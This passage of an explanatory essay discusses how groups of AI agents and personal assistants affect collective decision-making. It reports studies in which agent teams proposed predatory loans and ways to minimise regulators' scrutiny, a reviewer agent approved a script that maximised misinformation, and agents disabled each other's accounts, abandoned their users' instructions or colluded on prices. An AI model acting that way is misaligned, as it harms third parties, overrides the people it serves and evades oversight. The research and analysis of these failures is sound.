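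On average, the teams scored higher than single agents for business and lower for ethics. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It also planned how to minimise regulators' scrutiny.

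Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when the researchers left out all refusals, 78% of the ethics gap in the consultancy remained. Human raters also judged 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. They gave the teams an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Second, reviewers in the software teams were too lenient. One agent had written a balanced method for ranking articles, yet approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues note that human organisations fail in similar ways,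 even when their members mean well.

The researchers also tried 90 consultancy designs. The team's structure made little difference, and the choice of model mattered much more. The next table shows how far the team's ethics score fell below the single agent's with Opus 4.1 and with the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
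| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between the single agent and the team almost closed in two of the three settings. In the news task, both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Training a single model better can therefore improve a team, but a developer has to test the team to find out whether it has.

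This matters even to a single user, because an assistant that hands parts of a job to other agents is itself a team. If Ana's assistant had one agent research her letter and another write it, testing each agent alone might not show how well they would serve her together.

### Agents that follow the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups that typically had 50 copies of one model, each holding one of two opinions, such as support for mandatory or for voluntary voting. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's opinion and asked which of the two opinions it wanted to support. The agents did not divide up any work, gave no reasons and had no memory of earlier steps.

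Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For almost all the models and topics, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here β is the strength of conformity, h is how strongly the model leans towards the first opinion by default, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 2, and only 10% of the agents start with the opinion the model favours.

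| Lean h | Chance of choosing the default if the group is evenly split | Chance if 10% hold it | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 6% | About 96% hold the opposite opinion |
| 0.5 | 88% | 23% | Nearly all return to the default |

A group can get stuck on the opposite opinion only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. When the researchers started groups with 95% of agents against the default, the formula correctly separated the cases that recovered from those that didn't.

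Groups of Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few of them started with that view. Conformity also needs a majority to follow. In the paper's main example, groups that started evenly split moved to the model's default, so something other than conformity had to create the initial imbalance against it.

The title uses "misalignment" loosely, to mean only that a group departs from its model's default. Some of the pairs were as harmless as tea and coffee, and nobody has agreed that a model's default on mandatory voting is a standard it should meet. The prompt also gave agents nothing to base their choices on except other agents' opinions. Still, someone who tested one copy alone could badly mispredict what 50 copies would support.

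*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any number of those four songs. In some groups, agents could also see how many recommendations each song already had. The study used 13 models and 168,480 agents.

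The researchers measured herding by

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is a song's share of recommendations when agents can see the counts and q is its share when they can't. All 13 models herded. On average, their score was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times when the list put popular songs first. With popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its own appeal did, for every model.

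People also corrected their early mistakes more reliably than the agents did. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw download counts, popularity moved closer to the songs' own appeal in the second half of the experiment. Among the agents, the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. This comparison isn't exact because people listened to the songs and agents only read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people is needed.

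More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. The two results may be compatible, because an agent that sees only a list of opinions has little reason to resist the majority, while a capable agent that can also read the lyrics can form its own view.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had better reasons to resist a consensus, but most still failed. They had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that should have led the group to the right one. An agent with all the facts was right almost every time. After a discussion and a vote, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly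 about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Anthropic concludes that every model it tested had the abstract knowledge that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but wasn't disposed to act on it without prompting. A model could therefore pass a test on whether a majority can be wrong and still give way to one in a discussion. Human groups also tend to settle on what everybody already knows, and a town whose assistants all share this weakness can't count on them to bring out what only a few residents know.

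### Agents that serve different people

Most of these agents shared a task or had no user. Personal assistants serve different people, and Ana wouldn't want hers to support the building plan just because most other assistants did. Assistants also rarely see one another's private advice, so herding is a greater risk where they read reviews, comments and petitions that other assistants helped to write. The results from the consultancy may not carry over either, because the agents there could drop an objector from their emails, but Ana has a vote and a right to comment whatever other people's assistants do.

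A few of Anthropic's experiments come closer to Ana's situation. In one, three agents each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

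Agents that agree to a truce can behave well as a group but fail to serve each user faithfully. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers then abandoned their instructions. This was probably better than an endless fight, but two of the three users would have lost without being asked. Similarly, if Ana's assistant settled with Ben's by dropping her objection to the building plan, the office would have less conflict, but Ana would have lost her say.

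Agents that pursue separate interests can also collude or fail to cooperate. In a pricing game with three to eight agents, each maximising its own profit, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In another experiment, agents competed to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The citizens who flooded the town office had the same incentive, but agents can act on it much faster. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this would depend on their instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

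### Whether alignment has to be established again at each level

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues from experiments like these that alignment must be established again at each level of organisation. On this view, if a developer uses a model's alignment to justify releasing it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If groups of models need a separate standard, the original guarantee doesn't extend to them. The same problem arises when those groups deal with people, institutions and changing incentives.

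The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that alignment may fail to carry over and that someone has to check. Großmann concedes that the studies define alignment differently and that none shows its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The results for Opus 4.5 also suggest that safety training can sometimes carry over. Checking has no obvious final level, since towns belong to countries and countries affect each other. Großmann accepts this and calls for continuous monitoring instead of a single certificate. For example, if agents begin to overwhelm public submission systems, he wants developers and institutions to respond together.

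One objection, which Großmann himself makes, is that a bad collective result doesn't show that any assistant was misaligned. Courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time, and he thinks we should likewise judge an AI system against a target fixed in advance. Otherwise, people could call any harm "unintended" afterwards and count it as misalignment. In the forest town, all 1,000 assistants wrote honest letters that their users wanted to send. Calling them misaligned would give their developers nothing to fix, because no assistant should have written its letter differently.

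Ordinary politics already has this problem. Residents who each water their gardens in a drought can empty a reservoir, and voters who each have consistent preferences can produce majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Towns respond with water limits and voting rules rather than looking for better residents. Truong, Huang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, compare AI agents that share limited resources with people who share a common resource. They argue that groups of agents need institutions too, just as human societies have long used sanctions, norms and rules to sustain cooperation.

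The objection is right about blame, and it often points to a better remedy, but it doesn't show that existing institutions will cope. A limit of one comment per resident works much the same whether or not residents have assistants, but an office that judged who cared by the effort of writing needs another way to find out. The town has to check what each institution was relying on.

### What developers promise beyond the user

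Developers recognise duties to people other than the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), whose main authors are Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Under it, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, never manipulate them, and leave them free to reach their own conclusions. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

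The constitution also tells Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, though Claude doesn't act on their behalf. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. A separate passage covers harm to the structures that support "good collective discourse, decision-making, and self-government". Its two examples are illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and that Claude should avoid homogenizing views.

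OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as part of a case for AI that many people can understand and help shape, instead of AI that a few control. In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to protecting people's privacy and promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, but mention none to the promise on civic participation. The notes also describe earlier rules that agents should act only within limits the user has accepted and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions.

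Some breaches of these commitments would be visible in a single conversation, but others wouldn't.

| Commitment or aim | Could one conversation reveal a breach? |
|---|---|
| Don't deceive the user | Often, if someone can check the facts |
| Don't help anyone rig an election | Yes, if the request makes the purpose clear |
| Avoid making people's views more alike | No, someone has to compare many people with and without assistants |
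| Don't let models be used to erode civic participation | Yes for a campaign to keep people from voting, but not for a gradual decline |

A gradual decline might not count as a breach. OpenAI's promise concerns what people use its models for, and nobody in the forest town used an assistant in order to weaken the planning process. The constitution's main concern is likewise that Claude shouldn't actively take part in such harm. It asks Claude to refuse to be one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power would need. Claude can do this one conversation at a time because each request is part of the wrongdoing. In the forest town, Claude would have nothing to refuse because none of the 1,000 letters is wrong.

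A contractor can follow a building code because somebody has written one. The town can also limit how many houses share a sewer, which no contractor could work out from one client's plans. Similarly, an assistant can't tell from Ana's request how many letters the office has time to read. If the office published its limits, assistants could help their users stay within them.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. These tests are useful for detecting when a model breaks a rule, but they can't show what happens to a public office when a million copies of a model all follow the rules.

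Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions "that individual conversations may not reveal", and give this as one reason for issuing more specific guidelines. Anthropic could notice that thousands of people were asking Claude for help with the same planning case. But it wouldn't see letters people wrote with other companies' assistants, or know how well officials understood the letters they received. The office could learn more by asking a random sample of residents how much they care about the forest, then checking whether their letters would have led officials to the same answer.

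## The case that assistants strengthen collective self-government

Assistants can overload public offices by making it easy to write to them. They also make it easy to find people with the same complaint, agree on a demand and check that everyone keeps to the agreement. Large groups of ordinary people have usually found this too much work, so assistants could give the public power it has never had.

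### Cheaper bargaining

Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms, writing a contract and monitoring compliance. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically. An agent can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because it uses computing power instead of its user's time. It can also learn what its user wants from ordinary conversation. That makes matching systems practical even when they need each person to rank thousands of options, which hardly anyone would do by hand.

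The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute by private agreement. Shahidi and colleagues write about consumer markets, and Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the idea to public disputes. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, has in mind agents more capable than today's. In one example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price.

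Suppose the extra emissions would earn the factory $400,000 and cost each resident $60, or $600,000 in total. The plan would do more harm than good, but fighting it would take each resident $100 worth of time, so nobody does. If assistants reduce that time to almost nothing, bargaining can stop the plan whichever side the law favours.

| Starting right | What the two sides agree | Factory | Each resident |
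|---|---|---|---|
| Residents may refuse the emissions | Nothing, because the factory won't pay $600,000 | Forgoes $400,000 | Loses nothing |
| The factory may emit | Residents pay it $500,000 to stop | Gets $500,000 instead of $400,000 | Pays $50 instead of losing $60 |

The air stays clean in both rows, but in the second the residents pay for it. Krier accepts that bargaining can't decide who should start with the right and leaves that choice to courts and democratic politics. Poorer residents might also sell clean air cheaply because they need the money. He therefore suggests using prices to settle matters such as delivery routes and equal votes to settle matters such as a neighbourhood's character.

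### Where the bargain breaks down

In the second row, a resident who doesn't pay still breathes the clean air. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) shows how damaging this can be when people first choose whether to join a bargain and only those who join negotiate.

Suppose the factory would accept just over $400,000. Clean air is worth $60 to each resident, so at least 6,667 have to join before the group gains by paying. If more than that join, any one of them can leave, save her money and still get clean air. If exactly 6,667 join, the deal needs every member, but their combined benefit exceeds $400,000 by only $20, so each gains about a third of a cent at most. A joining cost of one cent is then enough to break up the group. Assistants could therefore cut the cost of organising from $100 to one cent and the deal would still fail. An assistant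 that served only its own user might also advise her to stay out.

Hong and Lim (2016) tested the same kind of game in a laboratory and found that voluntary participation damaged cooperation less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups. An all-or-nothing pledge could also help. If each resident promised to pay just over $40 only if all 10,000 did the same, nobody could drop out without losing the deal. But if one refused, the other 9,999 would be tempted to go ahead anyway, so the pledge works only if they can bind themselves not to.

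Unanimity causes another problem when people lose different amounts and only they know how much. Suppose residents have the right to refuse, the factory now stands to gain $700,000, and residents' losses are spread evenly between $0 and $120. The average loss is still $60, so the factory's gain exceeds the residents' total loss of $600,000. If the factory offers everyone $70, about 58% of residents will accept, and the chance that all 10,000 do is practically zero. Offering everyone $120 would cost $1.2 million, more than the factory would gain. If the factory instead pays each resident whatever she says she would lose, a good bargaining assistant has reason to exaggerate her loss. Mailath and Postlewaite's *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) proves more generally that if everyone must agree and people's valuations are private and independent, the chance that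 a group agrees to an efficient plan falls to zero as the group grows.

Krier's answer is a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest sum she would accept, and software turns these figures into an offer with the same payment for everyone. A common payment gives most members little reason to exaggerate, but somebody's figure still has to set it. If it must satisfy everyone, it will be close to $120 and the factory will refuse. If the club accepts $70 by majority vote, the deal goes through, but about 4,200 residents get less than they asked for, some by as much as $50. That may be reasonable, but the vote binds the minority, so residents need a fair procedure as well as good negotiators. Krier also suggests discouraging absurd demands by charging people a recurring fee based on the price they claim, though someone would need the authority to collect it.

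A deal also has to last. If the residents pay in advance, the factory can take the money and emit anyway. Economists call this kind of risk the hold-up problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies AI agents that write their own contracts to address it, and notes that many human societies rely on an outside authority to enforce promises. Assistants could monitor the factory's emissions continuously, but Krier agrees that only a court can make the factory comply. No outside court enforces a government's promises to its own citizens, but he hopes that automated auditing would make officials face greater consequences for breaking them.

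Some problems would remain even if negotiation and monitoring were free. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending that all the firms depend on. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day, AI does the same job for $30, and the worker's lost spending costs the industry $35. If there are ten equal firms, a firm that replaces the worker saves $70 but bears only $3.50 of the lost sales. With very many firms, each automates at twice the rate that would be best for all of them.

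Giving every worker a bargaining agent doesn't solve this. Workers can win severance pay, which narrows the gap, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms that aren't part of the negotiation. An agreement among all the firms wouldn't hold either, because each would profit by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can fully correct the problem. Their model assumes that displaced workers don't quickly find equally good jobs, but its point about bargaining applies more broadly, since making an agreement easier to reach doesn't help when the obstacle is that people gain by breaking it.

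Easier bargaining would outweigh the harms only if assistants brought together people who have similar interests and can enforce their agreements. Tenants with one landlord and a written lease meet those conditions much better than 10,000 neighbours whom air pollution affects differently. The other side's agents must also not cancel out the gain, as Kulveit fears they could. Personal assistants can find allies, but pooling pledges or bids requires a system run for the whole group, and making them binding requires a court.

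Easier coordination can also hurt the wider public. The homeowners around the town's forest could organise against new housing just as easily, while people who might have moved there don't yet know they have lost anything. Krier acknowledges this risk of "digital NIMBYism" and hopes that agents would also organise those who lose from a veto. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting an agent can make sense for each person even though the overall result is worse, as when tailored job applications overwhelm employers.

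### Helping groups deliberate

Bargaining takes people's wants as given, whereas in deliberation people exchange reasons and may change their minds before they decide. Citizens' assemblies deliberate well but typically have only 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They argue that AI could extend deliberation to far more people, at little extra cost per person, by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and keeping discussions civil.

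In a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, a language model suggested more considerate wording during partisan arguments, which improved mutual understanding without changing anyone's policy views. A 2025 study by Enríquez used a chatbot that asked people to explain their positions but added no information, and participants' views became less extreme. Braley and colleagues showed people accurate charts of what others believed, and found more agreement across party lines and more willingness to act together. A personal assistant could provide the first two kinds of help, but the charts require someone to have collected everybody's opinions.

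Enríquez and colleagues say these results show that parts of the process can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably in ordinary use. They also cite research by Zhu and colleagues showing that language models' summaries underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model reads contributions.

The best-known experiments, from 2024, tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues. It reads each group member's opinion, drafts a statement for the group and revises it after members criticise it. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. According to the abstract of *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, participants consistently preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) recounts that groups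 also ended up less divided. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised drafts tended to give minority views too much weight.

A newer Google DeepMind trial, with live discussions, is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions to divide real donations totalling $7,200 among charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, groups had no facilitator, an LLM facilitator that summarised the discussion, or one that watched for problems such as premature agreement.

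Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, though participants preferred having one. They mostly said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. Facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. In a town dividing $1 million, that would be $55,000, and if many towns used the same facilitator, it might push them all the same way. The discussions lasted only five minutes, and longer ones could produce better results. But the trial shows that participants' satisfaction is a poor test of a group tool, just as users' ratings are a poor test of a personal assistant.

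AI may be better at broadening a discussion than at bringing it to agreement. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Gilardi (2025) ran two randomised experiments with a bot that monitored a chatroom and added missing arguments. The bot significantly widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. If people in a town worry that their assistants all offer the same few points, they could use a similar bot.

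### Talking to an assistant or to each other

Most people talk to an assistant alone, so it matters whether private conversations bring the same benefits as deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the two, using the deliberative poll as its standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey questions before and after. In the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed topics from four earlier polls, covering 65 policy proposals, with one of six AI models, or chatted about travel.

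On average, the conversations moved opinion on the proposals in directions similar to the polls. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that assistants can help people reach more considered views, though Hewitt and colleagues caution that the same shift can happen in a different way.

However, the standard deviation of opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 fell by about 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the AI conversations. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 in the polls but not after the conversations. The evidence that the conversations widened the spread of opinion is weak, because the rise wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought opposing groups closer together. The polls also took place years earlier with different people. Still,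 residents who each consult an assistant may become better informed without learning to understand one another, since that understanding probably requires them to meet.

Meeting takes time, however. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save work for the organisers but not for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Ana's representative could then attend every hearing on the forest while she was at work. But if Ben's did the same, Ana and Ben would not hear each other's reasons, and each might reject a compromise their representatives had found fair. Enríquez and colleagues oppose this substitution because people gain understanding and empathy only by taking part.

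Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argued in 2024 that language models should stay at arm's length from formal democratic decisions but can strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. In the forest town, assistants could explain the plan, help residents find others who share their concerns and prepare questions for the council, but they wouldn't cast votes or write the decision. This would also help people whom public debate tends to ignore. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes Sharoff's argument that debate favours those who already know the right vocabulary, and that AI can help others turn everyday experience into clear arguments.

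The hard cases lie between the two spheres. If a model condenses 1,000 letters into two pages for the planning board, the board's members still make the decision, but they may never see a minority view that the summary leaves out. The board could treat the summary as a guide to the letters, read a random sample of them itself and let residents correct the summary before the vote.

AI-assisted deliberation could outweigh the harms if large numbers of people took part, if the facilitator didn't steer them, and if officials had to respond to their conclusions. Most trials so far test the discussion and stop before any public decision. The benefits that depend on people hearing one another also require a shared forum, and a company can sell a good personal assistant without providing one.

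### Whether people and institutions will push back

The remaining argument is that forecasts of disempowerment underestimate people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two such forecasts, *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In his view, both describe feedback that worsens each problem but omit feedback that would slow it down. They treat society as a passive recipient of technology, though people have repeatedly organised to resist disruptive technologies.

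He describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome:

- People act on what they believe AI is doing to them, whether or not they are right.
- Those who feel threatened organise, and so do those who benefit.
- Early decisions about technology and law are hard to reverse, so they can send countries down different paths.
- Governments differ in how far they regulate AI and protect workers, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.
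- Some people grow attached to AI, while others resist it because they feel it limits their freedom.

His examples range from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He says a "social singularity" occurs when the mere expectation of transformative AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

This is a serious gap in the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the public will win. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, that governments can suppress a revolt and entrench the existing order, and that conflicts over AI could turn violent. He offers a wider range of possible futures but doesn't estimate which is most likely.

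Jedlička's mechanisms also depend on people noticing a loss. Workers who lose their jobs know it, and can strike or vote accordingly. In the forest town, every resident has a helpful assistant and a well-written letter, so nobody feels they have lost a freedom. Treating each user well could therefore weaken the resistance he expects. Officials may notice first, as they did when long filings reached Germany's social courts, and those in a failing office have their own reasons to respond.

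In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a calmer case for adaptation. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on how people and institutions use it. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had reorganised their buildings and work around them, which took decades. On this view, society has time to adjust even if the models improve very rapidly.

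That reassurance is stronger for uses that institutions control. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses has to change its procedures first, so its slowness protects patients. A planning office has no such protection, because residents can start using assistants in a day without asking it. If that does damage, a slow-moving town may need years to repair it by changing how it consults the public.

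Adaptation would outweigh the harms only if institutions detected and corrected a problem before they lost the ability to do so. The town office could do this quite easily by surveying a sample of residents. It would be harder for a country whose voters, courts and regulators all relied on the same few assistants, because the assistants causing the problem might also supply the information people needed to notice it. In either case, personal assistants can help people organise and ask better questions, but the correction has to come from institutions that still work without the assistants.
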